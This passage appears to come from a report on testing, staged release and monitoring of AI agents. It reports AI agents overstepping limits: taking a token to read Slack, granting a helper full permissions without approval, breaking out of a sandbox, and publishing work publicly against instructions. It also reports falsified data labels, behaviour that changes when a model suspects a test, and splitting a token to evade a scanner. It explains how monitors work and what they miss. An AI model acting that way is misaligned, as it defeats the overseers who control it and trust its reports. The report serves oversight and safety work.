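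Sol received 73 flags at level 3 or above (0.135% of tasks) and Astra received 34 (0.063%). The difference is too large to be due to chance. Even at Astra's lower rate, a company running 1,000 such tasks a day would have about three serious flags in a working week. In one case, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, Astra set up a recurring helper agent, gave that agent every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions.

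The count may have fallen partly because Astra's misbehaviour is harder to detect. The monitor judged misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. This effect is probably smaller for the worst cases, because OpenAI's tests indicate that many highly destructive actions are visible without the reasoning. AISI treats its own counts of detected cheating as lower bounds, since its monitor may miss some instances.

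*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports Anthropic's November 2026 figures from tests in a sandbox that the company had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5. The Mythos 5.2 result is also relevant to Fable 5.2, which is widely available, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with extra safeguards on Fable.

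The fall from 39% is large. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% means very little, because Anthropic would need about 60,000 scenarios per model to distinguish a difference that small from chance. A rate of 3.1% is still high for an agent that often encounters such situations. If the scenarios are independent, the chance of at least one breach in 100 is 1 − 0.969^100, or about 96%.

### How many clean trials are enough

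Suppose the email assistant completes a test without a single failure. Its real failure rate could still be above zero, and the size of the test determines how far above. If the assistant fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

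(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If an agent fails each trial independently with probability p, its chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound is about 3/n. A company therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If one trial fails, it needs about 4,700 in total to support the same claim.

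A small test with no failures does not rule out a low failure rate. The Decoder reported that attacks on the browser agent running Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. If the scenarios are treated as independent trials, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.3%.

A small number of test runs can miss rare misbehavior. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra on a simulated research task in which GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000, or 0.17%. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times too, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

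Even 3,000 clean trials may not be enough for an assistant with a heavy workload. At 100 messages a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means one bad message every ten working days. That might be tolerable if the bad message is a meeting invitation sent to the wrong colleague. If it is a client's medical file, the company may want a rate below one in a million, which would take three million clean trials to show. Building that many realistic inbox tasks and checking the answers is impractical, so protection against such rare and serious harms has to come mainly from limits on access.

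The trials must also be independent, and they seldom are. A tester who writes 30 inbox scenarios and runs each one 100 times has 3,000 results, but if the assistant behaves much the same way each time it sees the same scenario, those results are worth closer to 30 trials, and the bound would be 10%. The formula also doesn't cover situations missing from the test. For example, testing the assistant on 3,000 varied emails from suppliers provides almost no information about what it does with a court order.

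Testers can learn more from a limited number of trials by choosing hard cases, as OpenAI did. A run without failures on tasks designed to provoke them is better evidence of reliability than one on routine tasks, such as handling newsletters. But the failure rate on hard cases does not estimate the rate in ordinary use, so a company needs trials of both hard and routine tasks.

### Attackers who try again

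An attacker who keeps trying can get past a well-trained agent, just as they can get past a filter that catches 95% of attacks. If each of 100 independent attempts has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. At the 0.21% success rate in OpenAI's internal test, that chance is still 19%.

Real attempts do not follow this formula exactly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in Gray Swan's test of Opus 4.5, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%.

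A likely reason is that the average hides large differences between situations. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success in half of all situations and no chance in the other half, the average is 1% per attempt. After 100 attempts, the attacker has succeeded in 87% of the weak situations and none of the strong ones. That makes 43% overall, compared with 63% if every attempt had a 1% chance. A company whose assistant is in the weak half still faces the 87% risk.

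Adaptive attackers break the assumption in the other direction, because they learn from failures and their chance of success can rise with each attempt. An attacker who has bought the same assistant can also test thousands of messages on a private copy and send the victim only one that worked. The victim's security team then sees a single email, and the relevant success rate is that of an attack selected because it succeeded in testing. Zou, Lin and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between models, so the attacker need not test on the same product.

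Safeguards slow attackers down. In the graphical-interface test of Opus 4.6, they cut the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. A test used to decide whether to widen an agent's access would therefore be useful if it reported success rates after one, ten and 100 attempts by people who have time to adapt to the defences. A fixed list of old attacks is useful as a quick check after each update, but a perfect score on it mostly shows that the developer has fixed the weaknesses it already knew about.

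### Differences between the test and the job

Summer Yue's agent worked for weeks on a small test inbox and then failed on her real one, because only the real one was large enough to make the software condense its record. A test inbox is likely to differ from a real one in other ways too. It may lack ten-year-old threads, badly scanned contracts or colleagues who share a surname because the tester didn't think of them.

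Replaying real tasks makes tests more realistic, but not fully so. OpenAI showed a model pairs of runs, one real and one simulated with Astra, and asked it to pick the real one. The model picked the simulated run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart, so the simulations were fairly realistic. But the tasks came from OpenAI's own engineers, and OpenAI warns that outside customers use the product differently. Each simulation also covered only the final turn, so it could easily miss an error that builds up over many turns.

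A test result can also go out of date when the agent changes. A company might test its assistant with an inbox and a file store, then connect a web browser later. The 0% and 17.8% for Opus 4.6 show that a result in one setting is a poor guide to results in another. The new tool may also complete the lethal trifecta by adding an outside channel that the tested version lacked.

Replacing the model has similar effects, even when the new one is better overall. Opus 5.5's resistance to prompt injection held steady or improved, but it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared in Anthropic's tests of agents without production safeguards. A company worried mainly about attackers would welcome the upgrade, but if it were worried about its own staff misusing the assistant, it would want to test again first.

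### Models that suspect a test

An agent may work out that it is being tested, which makes the test weaker evidence of how it will behave when the stakes are real. In Apollo's tests of Astra, the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in a UK government test.

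A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not by itself invalidate the result, because the model may note that a task looks artificial and then act as it would have anyway. In the replayed Codex tasks, Astra showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of runs and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI removed the tasks where either model showed it, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. This is decent evidence that stated suspicion did not cause the improvement, but it does not rule out an effect from unwritten suspicion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

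A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse than it would in deployment. In AISI's hacking exercises, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacks outside targets only when it has correctly concluded that they are fake, the 12% figure is weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks. But AISI points out that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of bounds. An email assistant could do damage in the same way if it mistook a real client for a test character.

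A company should make its tests resemble the job as closely as possible, including routine tasks that offer no temptation to misbehave. It should also compare the agent's behaviour in testing with its behaviour under supervision in its first weeks of use. If the two differ sharply, the company should give the test results less weight when it considers widening the agent's access again.

### Release gates tied to tested conditions

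A release gate is a decision point that an agent passes only if it meets stated requirements. OpenAI now has an internal gate that requires Astra-based models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them. Since test results vary so much with the tools, the setting and the attacker, passing should give an agent access only under the conditions tested. For example, an assistant that passed a test with internal mail and two tools should get access only to internal mail and those two tools.

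Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, propose choosing the measurements for each gate to suit the scenario the agent will work in. They want both outcome measures, such as how often the agent completes the task or causes a catastrophe, and process measures, such as how often it violates a constraint and how much of its activity the logs capture. The process measures matter because an agent can get the right result by improper means. For example, an outcome measure would record a success if the email assistant sent the correct contract after opening the folder with a colleague's password.

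Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, suggests several such measures, including an Unsafe Action Rate and a Time-to-Contain, all calculated from records of what the agent did. Agreed definitions would help more than names alone, since two companies can count "unsafe" actions very differently.

For the email assistant, an invented set of gates might look like this:

| Proposed widening | Conditions of the test | Result needed |
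|---|---|---|
| Send to colleagues without approval | Current model and tools, copies of full-sized inboxes, internal mail only | No wrong recipient or attachment in 3,000 varied tasks |
| Send to known clients without approval | As above, plus outside mail with planted attacks | The same, with no private data sent out after 100 adaptive attempts in each scenario |
| Send to anyone without approval | None that would settle the matter | Approval stays in place |

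The numbers in the table reflect a judgment about how much harm is acceptable, so a hospital should choose stricter ones than a florist. For the last row, no test of practical size would justify removing the approval step, because strangers can attack as often as they like and the effects of one successful attack may be irreversible.

After fixing a failure, the company should test the assistant on new cases. Rerunning the old ones shows only that the assistant can now handle those. OpenAI takes a similar precaution when it tests models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. Half of the prompts come from an attacker program that OpenAI kept out of training.

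The company also has to decide which later changes require a retest. These should include a new model, a new tool, a higher permission level, a new source of untrusted text, and switching off a safeguard that was running during the test. Repeating the full test for every minor software update would be so burdensome that people would find ways to avoid it. A workable compromise is to run a short fixed set of cases after each update and the full test after any change to what the assistant can read or whom it can reach. Until the full test is done, the assistant keeps its old permissions and any new tool stays disconnected.

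## Releasing to staff, testers, trusted organisations and then everyone

Once an agent has passed its tests, the developer usually releases it first to its own staff, then to a small number of outside testers, then to vetted organisations, and finally to anyone who signs up. Staff use the agent for real work, testers use it in unfamiliar ways and deliberately attack it, vetted organisations use it with systems that other people depend on, and the public includes some people who intend harm. Many releases skip a group, and some models are never released to the public.

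### Staff use

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the handling of a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model advances only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, the model runs in a sealed environment without internet access. OpenAI is this strict partly because the model has not finished its safety training, and partly because research experiments can be very large (10,000 agents worked on one mathematical problem) and no person looks at each action.

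Internal deployment takes the model out of that environment. Employees use it for ordinary work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI treats this move as a major change in risk. An agent that can edit its developer's code could damage the developer's products or safeguards before it is released to customers. Staff use therefore needs an entry condition, just as a public launch does.

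OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether it behaves as its developers intend, before staff can use it. Part of the evaluation tests for particular failures, such as bypassing a security restriction, and part replays past coding tasks. Passing does not by itself give all staff access. OpenAI restricted Astra's deployment at first, then offered it more broadly to staff as a coding agent. It also paused any work with Astra that did not yet meet the new safeguards. Employees who use Codex must normally also use Auto-Review, which checks actions that look risky and hands them back to the user.

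Staff use can reveal failures that tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which a limited group of employees used under monitoring. The model kept trying where earlier models had given up, and sometimes went around restrictions in ways that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks and added closer monitoring. When it replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

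This is a good example of a release moving backwards and then forwards again for stated reasons. Even so, the small stage did not fully contain the model. In one case it published its results on a public code site, although it had been instructed to share them only on Slack. OpenAI quickly closed the contribution, but other people had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries in the same public competition cite it. The method was a harmless improvement in training a small language model, but closing the page would have been just as late if the model had published customer records.

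Employees are also unrepresentative users. Many are engineers, and an email assistant that only programmers have used may never have dealt with a disputed invoice. Staff know the product's weaknesses, and few want to attack their own employer, so their use shows much more about how an agent behaves with real tools than about misuse.

### Testers and previews

Outside testers are a small number of people or organisations that a developer admits to find faults. OpenAI has third parties test its most capable models before public release. It also reviews the alerts that monitoring raised during staff use to see whether the underlying model's behaviour has changed.

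Developers often release consumer agents outside the company as "research previews". In January 2025, OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, for US subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan. OpenAI also limited what Operator could do on its own. It was meant to ask before sending an email or placing an order, and users had to keep watching it on email sites. In July 2025, OpenAI made Operator part of ChatGPT agent, which was also available to subscribers on cheaper plans.

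Anthropic released its browser agent to 1,000 Max plan subscribers in August 2025. It opened the agent to all Max subscribers that November and to every paying subscriber in December, then made it generally available in 2026.

A high price keeps the group of users small, but an attacker can also pay $200. A cap on the number of users limits the total damage. If one user in 1,000 suffers a serious leak each month, a pilot with 1,000 users has about one leak a month, which the developer can investigate thoroughly, while a product with a million users has about 1,000. Neither measure prevents prompt injection, because the attacker does not need an account.

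A preview's safety also depends on how well the developer tests the agent before widening access. Anthropic widened access in November 2025, before it had run the stronger attacks that suggested its 1% attack success rate was too low. Keeping the agent limited to 1,000 users for longer would not necessarily have revealed this, since few criminals attack a product with so few users. To learn what skilled attackers can do, a developer has to pay them to attack the agent during the preview.

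A new agent product may need its own release stages even when it runs on a model that is already public. On 29 September 2026, 26 days after Astra's release, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI describes dots as built on existing model and agent capabilities. But an agent that reads continuously has more chances to encounter planted text, and is more likely to do so while its user is asleep. People's use of Astra for single tasks would provide little evidence about these risks.

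### Models reserved for trusted organisations

Some releases are restricted because the model could help attackers, even if the product works well. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected defenders. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model for defence and get a head start on attackers. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

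The programme later took in about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The next version, Mythos 5, went to a small vetted group and then became unavailable. Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations after the US government approved this and lifted export controls on the model. Organisations that relied on Mythos 5 for security work lost it for a time, however safely they had used it. Anyone who joins a restricted programme needs a plan for losing access at short notice.

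Anthropic built the Fable models to offer everyone similar ability to Mythos, with safeguards that block or limit work in risky areas. Fable 5 was on sale by 3 September 2026, when Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, compared its price with that of OpenAI's new model. The public therefore waited at most about five months after Glasswing began. Mythos itself stayed with vetted users, so Anthropic could widen access to most of what the model can do without first concluding that Mythos was safe for everyone.

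The safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly on ordinary scientific work. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, score 74.6% and 75.3% on one benchmark of research tasks. The safeguards reduce performance more in cybersecurity and biology, by design. Security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. A bank or hospital may find that hard to accept. Some customers with an existing no-retention arrangement can keep it for now, and Anthropic plans to offer monitoring that works on data stored in the customer's own systems.

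OpenAI separates users by task through Daybreak, a programme for security professionals that began in May 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) describes two levels of access that OpenAI added on 10 August. Daybreak Blue lets software teams scan their code for flaws, check that patches work and analyse malicious programs. Daybreak Red uses a special model called GPT-5.6-Cyber and adds work such as finding out whether a new flaw is exploitable. In OpenAI's tests, the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of advanced security requests, Daybreak Blue completed 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%.

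At that point, Blue unlocked hardly any of the advanced work, and most of the extra danger and usefulness came from Red. Even the Red model refuses to look for weak points in live systems. OpenAI also said that from September participants would have to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device that stops someone from getting in with only a stolen password.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, had a more complicated release. OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards. On 1 September it announced that access for advanced security work would go first to a small group of alpha testers and then to more defenders through Daybreak Blue. The ordinary version went to a limited set of Daybreak organisations on 3 September and was due to reach paying ChatGPT users and developers "in the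 coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A stage of a few days is long enough to show that a safeguard keeps blocking ordinary work, but too short to reveal a data leak that the victim notices a month later.

OpenAI added a specialised successor, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, on 5 November, again through Daybreak. Google made a similar choice on 30 September, when it said it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

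| Restricted release | First users | Conditions | Wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 11 outside partners and over 40 other organisations, then about 150 more | Work on critical software, for defence | Fable 5, with safeguards, by 3 September |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Vetted security teams and life scientists | Verification, with 30-day data retention by default | Fable 5.2, with safeguards, on the same day |
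| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary version, 3 September 2026 | A limited set of Daybreak organisations | Membership of Daybreak | Paying users and developers over the following days |
| GPT-6 Astra, advanced security work | A small alpha group | Selection by OpenAI | More defenders through Daybreak Blue |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September 2026 | A limited group | Selection by Google | Withheld from the public at launch |

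In each of these cases the developer restricted who could use a capability. Vetting suits that purpose, but it does less to prevent honest mistakes. A bank's security team is very unlikely to use Mythos for crime, but it can still misconfigure an agent and lose its own files. Organisations with early access to a powerful agent should therefore still give it narrow permissions at first.

### A staged release for the email assistant

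The staged release of the email assistant should expand both its permissions and its group of users, but preferably one at a time. If a company gives the assistant to ten times as many people and lets it start sending email in the same week, and errors then rise, the company can't tell which change caused the increase.

The plan below is invented, for a company with 2,000 employees.

| Users | Permission level | Entry test | Move on when | Go back when |
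|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 builders, with copies of full-sized inboxes | Draft only | Alignment evaluation and a fixed set of planted attacks | Four weeks have passed and each failure has become a new test | The assistant tries to get around a restriction |
| 200 volunteers from every department, with live inboxes | Draft only | 3,000 varied tasks with no wrong recipient or attachment | Reviewers find no serious error in 3,000 sampled drafts over two months | A draft follows a planted instruction |
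| The same 200 | Send after approval | Attempts to send without approval all fail | Users reject at least 19 of every 20 deliberately wrong requests | A message leaves without approval, or users reject fewer than 16 in 20 |
| All 2,000 employees | Send after approval | The same attacks and tasks, repeated on the current version | Three months pass with no confidential file sent to the wrong person | The error rate rises clearly above that of the volunteers |
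| All 2,000 employees | Send to colleagues alone, and to outsiders after approval | 3,000 varied internal tasks with no wrong recipient or attachment | Known clients can follow after tests with persistent attackers | Any private data reaches someone without permission to see it |

The builders need to test the assistant on copies of full-sized inboxes, because the fault that later deleted Summer Yue's mail did not appear in her small test inbox. Using copies protects the original mail if the assistant fails. The copies still contain private messages, so the builders need permission to hold them.

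In the second stage, if each of the 200 volunteers gets 15 drafts a day, the assistant writes 3,000 drafts daily, too many to review. If reviewers find no serious errors in a random sample of 3,000 drafts taken over two months, that supports the claim that fewer than one draft in 1,000 contains one. A sample of the same size taken in a single day would miss the end of the quarter, when the finance department's mail looks quite different, so the condition sets a minimum time as well as a minimum number of drafts.

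Draft-only access also lets the mail system record each time a user changes the recipient or attachment before sending. Some users will simply have changed their minds, but a cluster of changes in one department suggests that the assistant misunderstands that department's work. The organisation can no longer collect this data once the assistant sends email by itself, which is one reason to stay at the draft stage for a while.

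A company should see thousands of successes before moving to the next stage, but one serious event is enough reason to return to the previous one. If an agent's draft follows an instruction planted in a message, such an attack can work, and the attacker can send the same message to everyone else. The company should then restore the previous permissions for all users by changing a setting that somebody has already practised changing. If going back means rebuilding the product, managers will be tempted to explain the event away.

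A smaller company would have to run each stage with fewer users for longer. With five volunteers and 15 drafts each per day, 3,000 drafts would take 40 working days. It might sensibly stop at the draft stage, since removing a few clicks would save little.

### A head start for defenders

Restriction is supposed to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had identified thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities by the time Glasswing launched. This shows that the model was useful, but a vulnerability remains dangerous until someone writes a patch and users install it. The number of flaws patched before attackers could find them would be better evidence that restriction gave defenders a head start.

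Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a mathematical model of this race. It compares four policies for a model that both attackers and defenders could use:

- keep it behind controlled access;
- give it to selected defenders, then publish the weights;
- publish the weights immediately with default safeguards;
- publish them with minimal restrictions.

Under controlled access, well-resourced attackers and excluded defenders both look for a substitute. They might steal the model, copy it by querying it, buy access through an intermediary or use a rival's release. Commey assumes that each group succeeds at a constant rate per year, λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years and its chance of success within t years is

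1 − e^(−λt)

The baseline sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After a year of restriction, attackers have a 61% chance of having a substitute, compared with 50% for defenders. In this example, the restriction delays excluded defenders more than the attackers it was aimed at. If the rates were reversed, it would favour the defenders.

Selected defenders are in a better position, but access protects nobody until they have put it to use. Commey counts a head start as real only if they deploy protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the exclusive period lasts τ years, the chance of this is

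μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the attackers' rate. The baseline value of μ is 2.5, which means an average of just under five months to deploy. An exclusive period of three months then gives defenders a 42% chance of a real head start, six months gives 60%, and no period, however long, gives more than about 72%. In one of Commey's less favourable examples, defenders take two years on average and attackers three months. A full year of exclusivity then gives only an 11% chance. Money for patching would help those defenders far more than another year of secrecy.

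The full comparison also includes the benefits of access, misuse by less skilled attackers, and the drawback that released weights cannot be recalled. With the baseline values, the best policy is an exclusive period of 1.72 years, slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs. Open weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, defenders first in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%.

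These percentages depend on the ranges of input values, which Commey chose to illustrate the argument, so they are not the probabilities that each policy is right. Controlled access is the best policy in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges are narrow and in 32.3% when they are wide. It also does much better when casual misuse is severe. A developer can use this model to see which quantities it would have to estimate, but not to choose its release policy.

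Several assumptions limit how well the results apply to real releases. The model treats a substitute as either adequate or useless, and it ignores leaks from the selected defenders. It also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. In practice, a new open-weight release can become available to both on the same day, and whoever can run and use it sooner then has the advantage.

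Commey's model has two further omissions that matter for agents. First, none of its four policies quite matches Fable or the public version of Astra, which anyone can buy but nobody can download, and which the developer can change or withdraw. Second, the model covers only harm from people who misuse AI, not harm from an agent acting without authorisation. If an agent might misbehave, limiting it to a few closely watched users is valuable even when every attacker already has an equally capable one.

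### Lost benefits and concentrated access

Restrictions also stop legitimate work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing vulnerabilities. The safeguards can interrupt tasks unrelated to security too, especially long ones.

Hugging Face had this problem after the break-in of July 2026, when its staff wanted AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commey recounts that commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands, which the safeguards treated as offensive use. Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an unrestricted open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. One incident does not show how often such refusals happen, and vetted access might have solved the problem if Hugging Face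 had arranged it beforehand.

Vetting has to happen before an emergency, and large organisations find that easier. Glasswing's launch partners included several of the world's richest technology companies. Starting with them protects many others, because billions of people use the software they maintain. But a regional hospital or a volunteer who maintains important free software may face the same attackers without the same tools. Anthropic set aside $4 million for open-source security organisations, far less than the $100 million in credits. OpenAI's later *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services.

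The developer's interests may also distort its choice. Controlled access keeps subscription revenue and usage data with the developer whether or not it gives defenders a head start. Commey points out that a company can therefore restrict a model for longer than is best for society. A company can also release a model too widely to win customers, while other people are harmed by its misuse. A published condition for ending each stage would make both problems easier to detect.

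### Substitutes and OpenClaw

How long a restriction can matter depends on how soon people can get a comparable model elsewhere. In July 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months in its 2025 evaluations. If the newer figure applied to Mythos Preview, comparable open-weight models would appear between August and November 2026. Anthropic was selling Fable by early September, so the restricted period lasted about as long as this gap would justify.

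The gap between releases is still an imperfect measure of how long attackers are delayed. Commey notes that AISI's evidence on longer attacks covers only a handful of simulated networks. A downloadable model may also be hard to run. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, eleven days after announcing the model, but recommends running it on at least 64 specialised processors. A criminal group may be able to rent these processors more easily than a small charity can. Other open models are cheap to use. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack, at advertised prices, cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

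The important substitute for an email assistant is another agent, such as OpenClaw, open-source software that anyone can install and connect to an inbox. No developer admits OpenClaw's users in groups or requires them to pass a test before they switch on deletion. Each user decides how much access to grant, and can give the agent full control of a work account on the same afternoon they first try it. Yue tried to proceed in stages, starting with a small inbox, but she had to devise the stages herself and the software did not enforce them.

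OpenClaw users still face some restrictions if their agent calls a hosted model, because the model's developer can refuse dangerous requests or close the account. If they run an open-weight model on their own computer, nobody else can do either. Even with a hosted model, these restrictions don't prevent ordinary mistakes, such as sending the right file to the wrong client, because the request looks legitimate to the developer.

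A company that releases its own assistant too slowly may push employees towards OpenClaw. If it tests the assistant for a year before anyone can use it, and 200 of its 2,000 employees connect OpenClaw to their work email in the meantime, it will have 200 unmonitored agents with full access. That is worse than giving 200 volunteers an assistant that can only write drafts. An early stage with narrow permissions reduces this temptation because employees can save time on drafts and searches from the first week.

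The company can also control access to the inbox, even though it cannot control who downloads OpenClaw. Its mail server can refuse connections from programs an administrator has not approved. It can issue approved programs credentials that let them read and draft emails but not send or delete them. An employee who prefers OpenClaw could then use it under the same limits as the company's own assistant.

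## Monitoring agents at work and taking access away

Releasing an agent in stages limits how many people an undiscovered fault can hurt, but somebody still has to notice the fault and stop the agent. Developers increasingly use misalignment monitors to detect faults. These automated systems check an agent's reasoning and actions, and can pause or stop unauthorised activity.

### What a monitor reads

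A monitor needs a full record of what the agent did. According to AiNews, OpenAI's monitoring system for its own coding agents collects the whole conversation, every tool call with its result, and the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). A second model checks whether the agent's actions were consistent with the user's request.

For the email assistant, such a record would show which messages it opened, which file it attached and why it chose the recipient's address. If a contract goes to the wrong supplier, investigators can tell whether the model confused two similar names or followed an instruction planted in a message. They would need to make the file system clearer in the first case, and search every other inbox that received the same message in the second.

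The monitor has to check the whole sequence of steps, because each one can look harmless by itself. OpenAI reports that, during staff use of its long-running model, a scanner blocked one of the model's actions because it contained an access token. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and put them back together later, so the complete token never passed through the scanner. The model wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

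OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company uses layered monitoring during development because reading everything with a large model would be expensive. Small detectors called activation classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to slower, more capable automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

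### What happens when Astra's monitor finds a problem

OpenAI extended this kind of monitoring to customers when it released Astra in September 2026. The monitor covers all external use of Astra with tools and checks for signs that the agent is exceeding its user's instructions, for example by moving sensitive data or making deletions nobody requested. It runs alongside the agent and does not approve each step in advance. According to Astra's system card, the actions the monitor can take after finding a potentially serious problem depend on how the customer accesses the model.

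| How the customer uses Astra | Monitoring | After a serious flag |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or Codex | Yes | The task pauses or ends, and the user may be able to review it and resume |
| Responses API (a connection for other companies' software) that keeps a continuous session | Yes | The task stops and cannot resume |
| Responses API, with separate requests that share no session | Yes, but the monitor cannot link the requests | The customer can receive an alert, but there is no automatic pause |
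| Chat Completions API, an alternative connection | No, because Astra cannot reason and use tools together there | None |

Suppose a ChatGPT user asks the agent to send a price list to three clients, and the agent starts opening payroll files. If the monitor pauses the task, the user may see an explanation and a list of the agent's actions, then decide whether to continue. If the task continues, the monitor stays on. OpenAI sometimes gives no detailed explanation because it has promised certain customers not to retain their data.

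The user can usually tell whether the assistant misunderstood the request, but is a poor judge of misuse if they are the one misusing the assistant. Business customers can therefore have alerts sent to their own security team.

If a company has built the assistant into its own software through the API, the task stops, perhaps after two of the three emails have gone out. The software then needs its own record of completed steps, or a second attempt will email the same clients again.

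### Costs and false alarms

OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its development monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors, although the figure varies widely between tasks. The percentage applies only to monitored use, not to all of OpenAI's computing, although Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called it "a fifth of the machine, spent watching the machine". For customers' use of Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions only a "significant compute cost".

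The other drawback is interruptions. Before the launch, OpenAI warned that its safety checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work. It plans to keep adjusting the system to reduce these interruptions, but has not published how often they happen.

Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms when serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a company's agents complete 20,000 tasks a month, and ten of them involve serious violations. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless tasks will produce about 209 alerts, 200 of them false. Staff who find nothing wrong 200 times may not look closely at the other nine. If the company cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, the monitor will produce about 29 alerts, and nearly a third will be real.

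The severity level that triggers a pause matters just as much. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks with Astra, its monitor flagged 13.6% of the tasks at one of the two lowest levels, which cover faults such as overstating success. Pausing for every flag would interrupt about one task in seven. The top level covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and outside artificial tests all its flags have been false positives. A sensible monitor would record minor faults for later study and pause only for serious ones.

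Severity is also hard to judge. When OpenAI replayed its long-running model's misbehaviour, one of the misses it rated as low severity was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on its machine. The command happened to time out, which seems to be partly why the rating was low.

### What a monitor can miss

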